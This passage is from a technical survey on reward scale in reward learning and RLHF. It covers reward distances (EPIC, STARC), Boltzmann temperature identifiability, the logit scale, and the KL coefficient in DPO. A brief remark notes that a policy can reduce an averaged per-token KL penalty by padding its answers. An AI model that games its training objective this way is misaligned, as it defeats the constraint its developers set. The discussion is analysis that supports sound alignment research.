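Euclidean distance fails the invariance check as a measure of how close a learned reward function is to the true one. It is the square root of the sum of the squared differences in reward over all transitions. In the three-state example, doubling all rewards moves the reward function by 7.8, and the correct shaping moves it by 31.5, but neither changes the best plan. Raising the reward for the direct route from 5 to 5.5 moves it by only 0.5, yet makes the direct route best.

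A better measure has to remove the differences that do not matter before it compares anything. Gleave and colleagues introduced one called EPIC in 2020, and *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) describes its two stages. EPIC first converts each reward function to a standard form, in which shaping has no effect:

C(R)(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + γ · (average reward on leaving s') − (average reward on leaving s) − γ · (average reward overall)

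The averages use fixed distributions of states and actions that the researcher chooses. If shaping has added γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward, the average on leaving s' contributes −γΦ(s') and the average on leaving s contributes Φ(s). These cancel the shaping term, except possibly for a constant that is the same for all transitions. EPIC then computes the correlation r between the two standardised reward functions, and the distance is √((1 − r)/2). Adding constants or rescaling by a positive factor doesn't change the correlation, so two reward functions that differ only in scale and shaping have a distance of zero.

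*Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* lists shifts, which add a constant to the reward, among the changes that preserve policies. In a task that ends, this is true only if the constant is also added to the zero-reward steps after the end, as the three-state example shows. An EPIC comparison on such a task should therefore include those steps.

The 2025 survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* compares the guarantees of EPIC and its successors. A small EPIC distance between the learned reward and the true reward guarantees that a policy trained on the learned reward loses little return. Since the distance is a pure number and the loss is in units of return, any such guarantee has to multiply the distance by a quantity in those units. In 2022 Wulfe and colleagues proposed DARD, which accounts for the environment's transition probabilities and predicts differences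 in behaviour more accurately than EPIC.

STARC, which Skalse and colleagues published in 2023, is a general recipe for such distances. It first replaces each reward function with a single representative of all those that differ from it by shaping or S'-redistribution. The representative can be the set of advantages under some fixed policy, such as one that acts at random, because neither change affects advantages. The recipe then divides each representative by its length to remove the scale, and measures the distance between the results. In the three-state example with a random policy, the distance is 0 for both the doubled and the shaped rewards, and 0.28 for the reward function with 5.5 on the direct route.

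According to the survey, STARC distances have both an upper and a lower bound. A small distance guarantees a small loss, and a large distance means that a substantial loss is possible. Any other distance with both properties must agree with STARC up to constant factors. EPIC lacks the lower bound in general because it doesn't depend on the transition probabilities, so the EPIC distance can be large between two reward functions that differ only on impossible transitions.

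More recent work adapts these distances to particular data and purposes. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* covers samples with only a small share of the possible transitions, where the averages in EPIC's standard form are hard to estimate. *Subtask-Aware Visual Reward Learning from Segmented Demonstrations* (2025) teaches robots from video, using a reward model trained to minimise its EPIC distance from a target. This training does not fix the scale of the learned reward, so a developer who later adds a penalty needs another way to set its size relative to the reward. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) defines a different distance for each use of the reward. For planning, the distance between a reward function and a positive multiple of it is zero because both have the same optimal policies. For comparing how well policies perform,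 the distance ignores rewards for steps that no policy can reach.

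## What is proved about the temperature in models of noisy choice

The catalogue of what choices reveal about a reward treated the inverse temperature β as known. Usually a researcher has only the choices and must infer both β and the reward from them. In the Boltzmann model, no number of choices is enough to determine both.

Choice probabilities in this model depend only on β times the difference in value between the options, so multiplying every value by c and dividing β by c leaves the probabilities unchanged. For example, a person picks the better option 1/(1 + e⁻²) ≈ 88% of the time whether the value gap is 2 and β = 1 or the gap is 20 and β = 0.1. The pair (cR, β/c) therefore fits any data as well as (R, β).

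The same holds for agents that act over time, because multiplying all rewards by c also multiplies all Q-values by c. It also holds for a second common model, in which an agent maximises its return plus a bonus for varying its actions. In *TRAIL-IRL*, Zhu, Fang and Zheng (2026) write the agent's score as the expected discounted sum of f − λ log π, where f is the reward at each step, π is the probability of the action taken, and the temperature λ is 1/β. The logarithm of a probability is a pure number, so λ has the unit of reward. Multiplying f and λ by c multiplies every policy's score by c, which leaves the best policy unchanged.

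This does not depend on the exponential function. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) considers any model that turns a reward function into a policy that gives every action some probability. Suppose the policy varies continuously with the reward but ignores the reward's scale. Then R, R/10 and R/1,000 all produce the same policy. Shrinking the reward further brings it arbitrarily close to zero, so by continuity R must produce the same policy as a reward of zero everywhere. The same argument applies to every other reward function, so the model produces one policy for all rewards and is useless. A continuous model in which rewards affect behaviour therefore needs a constant like β. The argument does not apply to perfectly optimal behaviour, which is not continuous. When two actions are tied, the smallest change in reward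 can switch the choice completely.

### Comparing two people's rationality

Suppose Alice picks the restaurant she likes better 88% of the time and Bob picks the one he likes better 73% of the time. The product of β and the value gap is 2 for Alice and 1 for Bob. Alice may choose less noisily, or she may care twice as much about where she eats. Saying that Alice is more rational than Bob is meaningless until someone puts their values on a common scale.

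Known money stakes can provide a common unit for comparing people's β. If Alice takes the larger of two sums 88% of the time when they differ by $2, and value is proportional to money over such small amounts, her β is 1 per dollar. If Bob does so 73% of the time, his is 0.5 per dollar. This comparison is meaningful, but it measures consistency per dollar, and Bob may simply be richer and care less about $2.

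Another option is to assume that the reward is the same in two situations. If Alice picks the better restaurant 88% of the time at leisure and 73% of the time in a hurry, and her tastes have not changed, then hurrying has halved her β. This ratio does not depend on the unit of value. Zhu and colleagues describe a 2025 method called IRLEED that makes a similar assumption across people. It estimates a separate β for each demonstrator by assuming that all of them share one reward, apart from individual biases.

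A researcher can also fix the scale by convention, for example by shifting each person's values to an average of zero and then dividing them by their root mean square. Suppose Alice's values multiplied by β are 1 for tea, −1 for coffee and 0 for milk, and Bob's are 1, −1 and −6. Both choose tea over coffee 88% of the time. Under the convention, Alice's β is 0.82 and Bob's is 2.94, so Bob looks 3.6 times as rational because he strongly dislikes milk. The convention gives a definite β, but it depends on how strongly people feel about everything on the list as well as on how often they err.

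### The same problem in econometrics

Economists use the Boltzmann formula, which they call the logit model, to study choices such as how people travel to work. In the 1970s Daniel McFadden based it on the idea that people always choose the option with the highest utility, but the researcher cannot see part of that utility. If the unseen parts are independent draws from the bell-like Gumbel distribution, the choice probabilities follow the Boltzmann formula. A large β then means the unseen parts vary little.

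Bierlaire, in *Note on the scale parameter*, writes the visible part as a sum of attributes, such as cost and travel time, each multiplied by a coefficient that represents taste. The scale parameter, which is β under another name, multiplies all of these coefficients. Researchers can estimate only the products from the data, so they usually set the scale parameter to 1. SAS's software manual *The BCHOICE Procedure (Experimental)* follows Kenneth Train's textbook in interpreting the resulting coefficients as effects relative to the standard deviation of the unobserved factors. The usual logit convention gives those factors a variance of π²/6, or about 1.6. Setting the variance to 1 instead would divide every coefficient by about 1.28 without changing any prediction.

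Suppose that in one city each extra minute of travel lowers utility by 0.10 and each extra dollar lowers it by 0.50, while in another city the figures are 0.05 and 0.25. People in both cities mind delays equally relative to cost. They value a minute at 20 cents, because the scale cancels when one coefficient is divided by the other. Either people in the second city care half as much about both time and money, or the unobserved factors vary twice as much there. Measured in dollars, the standard deviation of those factors is about $2.60 in the first city and $5.10 in the second.

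In 1993 Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere proposed a test for such comparisons. It first checks whether one group's coefficients are all the same multiple of the other's, and only then whether that multiple is 1. If the first check fails, the groups' tastes differ by more than scale.

Bierlaire warns that a scale parameter can exist even when the data do not identify it, and that this matters when someone applies a model in a new setting. If 88% of travellers choose a route in one town, and the unobserved factors vary twice as much in another town, 73% will choose an equivalent route there, even if tastes are identical.

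Alignment researchers often interpret the randomness in the formula as error, whereas econometricians interpret it as the effect of reasons they haven't measured. A commuter who sometimes takes the slower bus may be making a mistake or meeting a friend. The formula fits both cases equally well, so a low β is not by itself evidence of irrationality.

### Why noisy comparisons can reveal more than perfect ones

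Suppose a judge compares short pieces of behaviour by their return. Skalse and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons reveal the exact reward for every possible transition if the judge makes Boltzmann errors, but reveal less if the judge never errs.

The judge's error rate gives information about the size of rewards, as a Boltzmann-rational agent's mistakes do. Suppose β = 1 and the judge compares a single step with an empty piece of behaviour, whose return is 0. If the judge prefers the step 88% of the time, the step's reward must be about 2. A perfect judge would always prefer the step, whether the step's reward was 2 or 2,000.

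Perfect comparisons never reveal the scale of the reward, and in some environments they reveal only the order of the rewards and which of them are zero. In others, comparisons of longer pieces of behaviour also narrow the possible ratios between rewards. For example, if a perfect judge prefers one step of type A to one step of type B, but prefers two steps of type B to one of type A, then with a discount factor of γ = 0.9 the reward for A is between 1 and 1.9 times the reward for B.

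The theorem about noisy comparisons assumes that β is known. If β were unknown, the comparisons would still determine the ratios between rewards, because the empty piece fixes the zero point, but they would not determine the unit.

Even the ratios depend on the exact form of the noise. If a judge errs 10% of the time however much the rewards differ, we can recover only the order of the rewards from the judge's choices. Suppose instead that a judge prefers one step to nothing 99.9% of the time and another step to nothing 88% of the time. The first reward is about 3.5 times the second under Boltzmann noise, but about 2.6 times if the errors follow a normal distribution.

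The amount of data also limits how precisely a researcher can estimate the value gap. If a judge with β = 1 prefers the better option in 88 of 100 comparisons, the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 1.4 to 2.6. At a gap of 10, the judge errs once in about 22,000 comparisons, so a researcher with a realistic data set would see no errors and could not distinguish a gap of 10 from a gap of 20 by comparing the two options directly.

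Assuming the wrong β does little harm if the learned reward is used only to rank policies. If the true β is 1 and a learning algorithm assumes 10, the algorithm recovers R/10, which ranks all policies correctly. Skalse and Abate prove that a wrong β is the only error in the Boltzmann-rational model that is guaranteed to preserve the ranking. If a developer needs only the optimal policy, the demonstrator's errors can take any form, as long as every action has some probability and the best actions are the most likely in every state. However, even a small error in the discount factor γ can lead to a reward function with different optimal policies in any environment where actions affect what happens next.

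The factor of ten matters when a developer subtracts a penalty from the learned reward, adds another person's reward to it, or fits one model to pooled data from people whose β differs.

### Negative β, and planners in general

The algebra also allows c to be negative. With c = −1, the pair (R, β) becomes (−R, −β), which describes someone who wants the opposite and usually chooses what they want less. The product βR is the same, so the choice probabilities are too. Researchers rule this out by assuming that β is positive, which is questionable because people systematically act against their own goals.

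In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), Mindermann and Armstrong generalised the problem. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner, which is any rule that turns a reward function into a policy. The planner includes all the person's biases. They assume an observer already knows the person's whole policy, and ask which pairs of planner and reward function could have produced it.

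Any reward function is consistent with a person's policy, because a planner that ignores the reward and always produces that policy can be paired with any reward. An AI system that tries to help the person therefore has no policy that is safe under every reward function. By a theorem that Mindermann and Armstrong take from Everitt and colleagues, for every policy the system could follow, there is some reward function under which its loss is at least half the greatest possible loss.

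Scientists usually deal with such ambiguity by preferring simple explanations. Mindermann and Armstrong measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it, and show that several absurd pairs are about as simple as any pair can be.

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Ignores the reward and produces the observed policy | 0 for everything |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the action the person takes, 0 for any other |
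| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the action the person takes, 0 for any other |

A program for any of these pairs needs only a description of the policy and a few extra lines. Flipping the sign of both the planner and the reward also takes only a few lines, so a reasonable description of a person is about as simple as one that reverses all of the person's preferences.

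Mindermann and Armstrong also argue, without a proof, that the reasonable description is much more complex than the absurd ones. It has to specify each bias in detail. For example, in one experiment the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The description also has to settle what counts as a bias, which people disagree about. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that inferring preferences requires normative assumptions, which are assumptions about what people want or what counts as rational that observation alone cannot supply.

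One objection to this last step is that the shortest program that produces a person's behaviour may apply a biased planner to a reward, if that is roughly how the brain works. A program for an absurd pair would then contain the reasonable pair plus a few extra lines, so the reasonable pair would be the simplest. The complexity of human biases does not rule this out, because it makes the behaviour complex too. Reasoning similar to that in the last step would also threaten physics, since one could describe the universe by an empty starting state and a law that lists every event.

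The reversed pair remains a problem despite this objection, because the two descriptions differ in length by only a few symbols, and which is shorter depends on the programming language. Physicists can also test laws by their predictions, which would not help here because all the pairs predict the same behaviour. The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that we treat things as having beliefs and desires in order to predict them. *preferences as an instinctive stance*, a later post on the Alignment Forum, contrasts this with assigning preferences to people, which it says we do to find out what they want and satisfy it.

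Another reply, that people tell us about their biases (for instance, by saying they would exercise more if they were more rational), depends on the normative assumption that such statements are honest reports. This assumption is plausible, but speaking is also behaviour, and we can construct a planner that makes someone say such things regardless of what they want.

### Separating rewards from temperatures in a mixed group

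TRAIL-IRL is a method for a group whose members may differ in both reward and temperature. It sorts unlabeled trajectories into K reward classes and H temperature classes. Every reward can occur with every temperature, so there are K × H combinations.

Zhu and colleagues first work out which pairs of reward and temperature produce a given policy π. They are all the pairs with λ > 0 and

f(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ · (average of v over the next states),

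where v can be any function of states. The terms in v are potential shaping. One policy therefore leaves undetermined one number for each state, plus the temperature.

Two constraints remove this freedom. Centring requires the actions' rewards in each state to have a weighted average of zero, which removes the shaping and fully determines f/λ. The unit-norm constraint then requires the weighted root mean square of f to be 1. The weighted root mean square of f/λ is therefore 1/λ, which is β, so β is by definition the overall strength of the fitted preferences, as in the drinks example. An agent that acts completely at random is an exception, because its centred reward is zero and cannot be scaled to a norm of 1.

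Under these constraints, Zhu and colleagues prove that sufficiently long trajectories determine the rewards, the temperatures, the number of classes and the share of trajectories in each combination. The proof assumes that the environment and γ are known and that every state can be reached from every other. For a given K and H, a length of 2KH times the number of states, minus 1, is enough.

They also prove that a mixture in which everyone has the same temperature can never match a mixture with several temperatures, if both have the same number of combinations. This result depends on the unit-norm constraint. Without it, replacing each pair (f, λ) by (f/λ, 1) would give everyone a temperature of 1 and leave all behaviour the same. The data can support the claim that some groups have proportional rewards, which restricts how those groups can behave. Whether to assign the factor of proportionality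 to the reward or to the temperature is a matter of convention.

Whether different reward classes share the same temperatures also depends on the convention. Suppose two reward classes each have the temperatures 0.5 and 1.5. The norm weights some states more than others, and a researcher could choose weights that halve the norm of the first reward and leave the norm of the second unchanged. The first reward must then be doubled to restore its norm to 1, which doubles its temperatures to 1 and 3. The model then needs four temperatures instead of two. The ratio of 3 within each class does not change, because the trajectories being compared have the same reward.

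Zhu and colleagues tested the method on simulated agents in a grid of 80 cells. With ten-step trajectories, it often failed to identify which combination an agent belonged to, but longer trajectories improved both the sorting and the estimated rewards. With 300 trajectories of 1,000 steps, BIC, a standard criterion that penalises extra parameters, selected the correct numbers of classes in 90% to 100% of runs. The method also predicted new trajectories better than mixtures with one temperature and unit-norm rewards. The median advantage was at most about 0.002 nats per action, or about 2 nats over 1,000 actions.

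They then applied it to 140 autumn migrations by 79 white storks. The model with the best BIC had four reward classes and three temperatures, 0.54, 0.80 and 1.05, although a model with three reward classes scored almost as well. The best model with a single temperature scored far worse, but the unit-norm constraint prevented it from giving some birds weaker preferences than others. The fitted model has 30 parameters. A model with a common temperature of 1 and separate rewards, free in scale, for each of the 12 combinations would have 71, so assuming proportional rewards saves 41 parameters.

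The identification theorem does not guarantee the result for the storks. With 7,893 map cells and 12 combinations, the theorem's sufficient trajectory length is 189,431 steps, but the birds' trajectories averaged about 74. Shorter trajectories may still be enough, since the theorem does not show that this length is necessary.

Younger birds were more likely to belong to a class that migrated southwest, and older birds to one that stayed in the north. Within a reward class, birds with higher temperatures flew less direct routes. They also tended to be further ahead in the group. Going from the lowest temperature to the highest was associated with moving up about a quarter of the way from the back to the front. Zhu and colleagues connect this to earlier research on flocks, where the lead birds circled irregularly in search of rising air and the followers used their movements as a guide. A high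 temperature in these birds may therefore reflect a search for information that the model leaves out of the reward.

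## What the algebra of the KL penalty says about its coefficient

Developers often train a language model to maximise its expected score from a reward model minus κ times its KL divergence from a reference policy, usually the same model before this stage of training. The policy that maximises this objective has the same exponential form as Boltzmann choice, so the trade-off between reward and temperature appears here too. The KL coefficient κ acts as the temperature, but developers choose it rather than infer it.

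*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the KL penalty. It keeps the policy near the kinds of answers on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) describes a 2023 experiment that illustrates the first reason. As training moved a policy away from its starting point, its score from the learned reward model kept rising, but the score from a more reliable reward model peaked and then fell.

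### The optimum and the unit of κ

Take a single prompt, and let π_ref(y) be the reference policy's probability of giving answer y, and r(y) the reward for that answer. Define a new policy by

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/κ) / Z,

where Z is the sum of π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/κ) over all answers, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = κ log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + κ log Z. If we substitute this for the reward in the objective of any policy π, the reference policy cancels:

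expected reward − κ KL(π from π_ref) = κ log Z − κ KL(π from π*).

The term κ log Z is the same for every π. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so π* is the unique best policy. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives this proof in two lines. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (Dymetman, 2026) reaches the same result without calculus and traces the formula to earlier work in control theory and reinforcement learning that language-model researchers largely rediscovered.

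The KL coefficient κ has units of reward per nat. The optimum depends only on r/κ, so multiplying the rewards and κ by the same factor does not change it. Song and Zhu (2026) make this explicit in *Potential emergence in LLM agents* by giving the reward and the KL penalty separate weights and dividing one by the other, so that only the ratio of the weights matters.

The formula also implies that the policy's odds between two answers are the reference odds multiplied by exp(gap/κ), where the gap is the difference in reward. κ is therefore the extra reward an answer needs to offset each nat of disadvantage under the reference policy. Suppose the reference policy gives one answer a thousandth of the probability of another, a disadvantage of 6.9 nats. At κ = 0.5, the rarer answer needs 3.45 more reward to become equally likely.

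The zero of the reward, by contrast, can be chosen freely for each prompt. A number f(x) that depends only on the prompt x cancels when added to the reward, just as a shift of all utilities cancels in the Boltzmann model. Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by such an f(x), and prove that equivalent functions produce the same optimum and the same Bradley–Terry preferences. This is potential shaping again, because if a whole answer counts as one action that ends the task, the shaping term is −Φ(x), which depends only on the prompt.

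Suppose the reference policy gives two answers equal probability, one answer earns 1 more reward than the other, and κ = 0.5. The optimal policy then favors the better answer by odds of exp(2), or about 7.4 to 1, so it gives that answer 88% of the time. Its KL divergence from the reference policy is 0.33 nats. If the rewards are multiplied by 10 and κ stays at 0.5, the odds become exp(20), and the policy gives the worse answer about once in 485 million samples. Raising κ to 5 returns the better answer's probability to 88%.

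Two papers that report κ = 0.5 may therefore describe very different constraints, and readers can't compare them without knowing how much the rewards vary. One solution is to compare results without using κ. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) compares two training algorithms by running each with many coefficients and plotting final reward against final KL divergence. This works as long as the same reward model scores both algorithms.

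### Rewards in log-odds

A reward model fitted with the Bradley–Terry formula has a natural unit, log-odds. With β set to 1, as is usual, the difference in reward between two answers is the log-odds that a person prefers the first. Log-odds are pure numbers, so κ is too. The optimal policy then multiplies the reference odds by the preference odds raised to the power 1/κ.

For example, if 60% of people prefer one of two answers, the preference odds are 1.5. If the reference policy gives both answers equal probability, the optimal policy gives the preferred answer 60% of the time at κ = 1, 69% at κ = 0.5 and 98% at κ = 0.1.

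Other rewards have no such link to log-odds. If the reward is a dollar value, κ is in dollars per nat. If the reward is the share of tests that a program passes, a κ of 0.1 with shares measured from 0 to 1 is equivalent to a κ of 10 with shares measured as percentages. A developer therefore can't infer a good κ for training on test results from one that works well with a preference model. A developer who adds the two rewards together also needs to decide how much of one is equivalent to a unit of the other.

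A theorem can also leave a unit unstated. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, bound the error from judging a policy on a limited sample. Their bound contains the factor 1 + 2κτ, where τ is a cap on the size of the log-ratios, in nats. Since κτ is an amount of reward, the 1 must be too. It is the range of the reward, which they assume lies between 0 and 1. With κ = 0.1 and τ = 5, the factor is 2. If the reward is rescaled to run from 0 to 100, κ becomes 10 and the factor should become 200, but leaving the 1 unchanged gives 101.

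Even a κ that is a pure number does not carry over from one data set to another, because log-odds depend on how consistent the annotators are. Suppose two groups of annotators have the same tastes, but the first picks the better of two answers 73% of the time and the second, more careful group picks it 88% of the time. The fitted rewards of the two answers differ by 1 for the first group and by 2 for the second. With κ = 0.5 and equal reference probabilities, the optimal policy gives the better answer 88% of the time in the first case and 98% in the second.

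The same dependence appears in Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), Rafailov and colleagues' method for training on preferences without a separate reward model. They replace the reward in the Bradley–Terry formula with κ log(π/π_ref) + κ log Z. The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels, and a developer can fit the policy directly to the preferences. Kruzhilov (2026) points out in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* that the coefficient in DPO is κ/s, where s = 1/β is the scale of the annotators' noise. Most papers set s to 1, so the coefficient looks like κ itself.

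*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) learns a separate value of this scale for each prompt, between 1/2 and 2, and requires the geometric mean over the training prompts to be 1. The learned values show which prompts have noisier comparisons than others, but their overall level is a convention, since changing it would be indistinguishable from changing DPO's coefficient.

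### How closely training follows the formula

The derivation lets the policy be any probability distribution, but real training adjusts a network in a limited number of steps. Song and Zhu measured the difference on two tasks with known rewards. They trained a language model, Qwen3.5-9B, to choose which of eight safety tests to run next, and separately to choose the next of twelve checkpoints in a physics problem. Training lasted eight rounds with κ = 0.375, and each round used the policy from the previous round as its reference.

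If every round had reached its optimum, the factors exp(r/0.375) would have multiplied, and eight rounds would have equalled one round at κ = 0.375/8, or about 0.047. The measured behaviour corresponded to coefficients 3.04 and 3.45 times as large, about 0.14 and 0.16. With this correction, the formula's predicted changes in each choice probability correlated with the measured changes at 0.76 and 0.89. When Song and Zhu repeated the safety task with other coefficients, the correction was close to 1 for κ of at least 1.5. They attribute the larger corrections at small κ to too few training steps and samples. A small κ can therefore describe a policy that training never reached, and what κ means also depends on how often the developer replaced the reference policy.

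In DPO, making the coefficient very small can keep the policy close to the reference policy instead of letting it move further away. Kruzhilov trained a four-billion-parameter model with plain gradient descent at a fixed learning rate. The KL divergence from the reference policy rose from 0.54 to 0.83 nats per token when the coefficient was lowered from 0.01 to 0.002, as the formula would suggest, but with much smaller coefficients the policy hardly moved. The coefficient also multiplies the gradient, so lowering it shrinks every training step. Optimisers that adapt their step size partly hide this effect.

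The DPO loss depends only on the product of the coefficient and a margin. The margin is the increase in the preferred answer's log-probability during training minus the increase in the rejected answer's. A coefficient of 0.1 with a margin of 10 gives the same loss as a coefficient of 0.01 with a margin of 100, although the second policy has moved much further. Kruzhilov therefore warns against comparing losses between runs with different coefficients.

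### Bits, tokens and centimetres

The value of κ also depends on whether the KL divergence is measured in nats or bits. One bit is 0.693 nats, so a κ of 0.5 per nat equals 0.347 per bit. If a programmer computes the KL divergence with base-2 logarithms but keeps κ at 0.5, the optimum contains 2^(r/κ) instead of exp(r/κ). In the example with two answers, the odds become 4 to 1, and the policy gives the better answer 80% of the time instead of 88%.

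Measuring the KL divergence over a whole response instead of per token changes its value by a larger factor. A token is the word or piece of a word that a language model produces at each step. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) explains that the KL divergence of a response is the expected sum of the divergences at its tokens. A divergence of 0.01 nats per token over 500 tokens adds up to 5 nats. With κ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.5 if the program sums over tokens and 0.001 if it averages, so a developer who averages would need a κ of 50 to get the same penalty.

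No single factor converts between the summed and averaged KL penalties if responses differ in length. With averaging, the penalty for a 1,000-token response with a total divergence of 5 nats is half as large as for a 500-token response with the same total. A policy can therefore reduce its penalty by padding an answer with text that the reference policy would also have written.

Splitting text into more tokens does not by itself change the total penalty, although *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns that the total depends on how a system splits text, and that rare words incur a higher penalty because they consist of more pieces. If training doubles the probability of "2024" as one token, the log-ratio is 0.69. If the text is split into "20" and "24", and training doubles the probability of the first piece and leaves the second unchanged, the total is still 0.69, but the average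 per token halves. Two models with different tokenisers may still give the same text different probabilities, and then the totals can differ.

*The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* (2026) notes a related imbalance within a response. A one-token decision contributes one term to the KL sum, while a passage of reasoning contributes 100 to 500, one for each token. The terms can differ in size, however, and a passage that closely follows the reference policy adds almost nothing to the penalty, however long it is.

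Programs usually estimate the divergence of a response by summing estimates for its tokens, as *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) describes, but they can differ in how they turn the sum into training updates. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) compares two methods. One computes each token's penalty from its own log-ratio and those of all later tokens, and the other uses only the token's own log-ratio. Only the first discourages an ordinary-looking opening word that leads into a long and unusual passage. A report that gives κ should therefore state which method the program used and whether it summed or averaged.

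Some algorithms reward a policy for its entropy, a measure of how spread out its choices are, instead of penalising KL divergence. For a finite set of actions, *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) states that minus the KL divergence equals the entropy plus the average logarithm of the reference probabilities. If the reference policy gives every action the same probability, the last term is constant, and Dymetman notes that the two objectives are then equivalent.

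With continuous actions, entropy is minus the average logarithm of a probability density, so it depends on the unit of length. If a robot arm's position is drawn uniformly from a half-metre range, the entropy is −0.69 in metres and 3.91 in centimetres. Switching from metres to centimetres adds ln 100, or 4.61, to the entropy for each dimension of the action, but does not change the KL divergence.

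The added entropy is the same for every policy, so it does no harm if all episodes have the same length. If the agent can end the episode, the added entropy acts like a constant added to the reward at every step. With a weight of 0.1 per nat and a three-dimensional position, switching from metres to centimetres adds 1.38 to the reward for each step before the episode ends. A designer who sets a target for the entropy must also convert the target.

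Under an entropy bonus, changes of coordinates that stretch some regions more than others alter the ranking of policies even when episodes have equal length. Suppose an agent chooses a speed between 1 and 100 metres per second, and all speeds earn the same reward. An entropy bonus on speed makes the agent choose uniformly, so 9% of its choices are below 10. If the programmer describes the action by the logarithm of the speed, the same bonus puts half of them below 10. A KL penalty would give the same behaviour in both cases, provided the programmer also converts the reference distribution.

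### Rules that need less than a unit

A developer can avoid choosing κ by using a rule that takes less information from the reward. A KL budget maximises the expected reward subject to a limit on the KL divergence, such as 0.33 nats. The solution has the same exponential form as before, with κ at whatever value uses up the budget. If the rewards grow tenfold, so does that κ, and the policy doesn't change. The budget thus treats the reward as an interval scale. (Its limit is still in nats per response or per token, so it needs the conversions above.)

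Best-of-n sampling draws n answers from the reference policy and returns the one with the highest reward. A quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, ranks the reference policy's answers by reward and samples from the top fraction q. Both use only the order of the rewards, so replacing the reward with any increasing function of it, such as its cube, gives the same policy. When no two answers tie, the KL divergence from the reference policy does not depend on the rewards either. It is ln n − (n − 1)/n for best-of-n, which is 1.84 nats for n = 16, and ln(1/q) for a quantilizer, which is 2.30 nats for q = 0.1.

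In the following table, each rule is set to give the better of two equally likely answers about 88% of the time when their rewards differ by 1. The last column is for a different prompt, on which the reward model mistakenly gives a reward of 10 to an answer with a reference probability of one in a million, and 0 to all others.

| Rule | Gap of 1 | Gap of 10 | Gap of 0.01 | Overrated rare answer |
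|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty, κ = 0.5 | 88% | Over 99.9999% | 50.5% | 99.8% |
| KL budget, 0.33 nats per prompt | 88% | 88% | 88% | 3.5% |
| Best of 3 | 87.5% | 87.5% | 87.5% | 0.0003% |
| Quantilizer, top 57% | 88% | 88% | 88% | 0.0002% |

The three rules without κ move the policy as far for a reward gap of 0.01 as for a gap of 10. A KL penalty leaves the policy almost unchanged for the smaller gap, because the gain is too small to justify the divergence. A limit on the average divergence over many prompts is less extreme than the other rules, since it uses one κ for all the prompts and allows more divergence where the gaps are large, but it requires rewards to be comparable between prompts.

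Rules that use only the order of rewards limit the damage from an overrated answer. Best-of-n can multiply an answer's reference probability by at most n, and a quantilizer by at most 1/q, however large the mistaken reward. With q = 0.1, the average harm that the reward leaves out is at most ten times what it is under the reference policy. The same limits also restrict how much these rules can raise the probability of a rare answer that really is excellent.

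A method without a KL penalty can still need a parameter measured in units of reward. Wang and colleagues train without an explicit penalty and choose the policy whose worst possible shortfall is smallest, given that the learned rewards for a prompt may be wrong by a total of up to δ. With a small δ the policy follows the learned reward, and with a very large one it gives all answers equal probability. Because δ is an amount of reward, a developer who multiplies the rewards by ten without changing δ is trusting the reward model ten times as much, perhaps without noticing.

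### Fixing the scale as a modelling choice

Another response is to put every reward on a standard scale before training. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, argue that this scale is an added convention that the preferences do not supply, and that it can affect exploration and the stability of training.

One of Kim and colleagues' examples is group normalisation, which subtracts the average reward of several answers to a prompt and divides by their standard deviation σ. The subtraction only shifts the zero of the reward scale, so it doesn't affect the optimum, but the division changes the effective κ. Kim and colleagues give the new value as κ/σ. However, the exponent in the closed-form optimum becomes r/(σκ), so the effective coefficient on the original reward scale is κσ. If σ = 2 and κ = 0.5, that coefficient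 is 1. For two answers that are equally likely under the reference model and differ in reward by 1, the optimal policy then chooses the better one 73% of the time instead of 88%. A developer would divide κ by σ to undo the change.

Their other example gives the answer "I don't know" a reward of 0, correct answers a positive reward and wrong answers a negative one. This gives zero a fixed meaning but leaves the unit open. With rewards of 1 for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one, answering has a positive expected reward when the model's confidence is above 75%, and rewards of 10 and −30 give the same threshold. But under a KL penalty, the two versions lead to different policies. At 80% confidence, the expected reward for answering is 0.2 in the first version and 2 in the second. With κ = 0.5 and a reference policy that answers half the time, the optimal policy answers 60% of the time in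 the first version and 98% in the second.

Kim and colleagues propose modeling preferences by regret, which is how much less an action achieves than the best policy would from the same point. Regret is a difference, so it has no arbitrary zero, and potential shaping cancels out of it. They conclude that learning doesn't require committing to a particular reward scale. This is correct for the zero but not for the unit, because doubling all rewards doubles every regret, which changes the probabilities their model computes from regret differences with an exponential. Their loss keeps a coefficient in front of the log-ratios, which they set to 1 in their experiments, compared with 0.1 for DPO. As in DPO, this coefficient is the ratio of κ to the scale of the annotators' noise, so a developer who picks its value with a particular κ in mind is making an assumption about how often the annotators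 err.

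## What is proved about adding up different people's utilities

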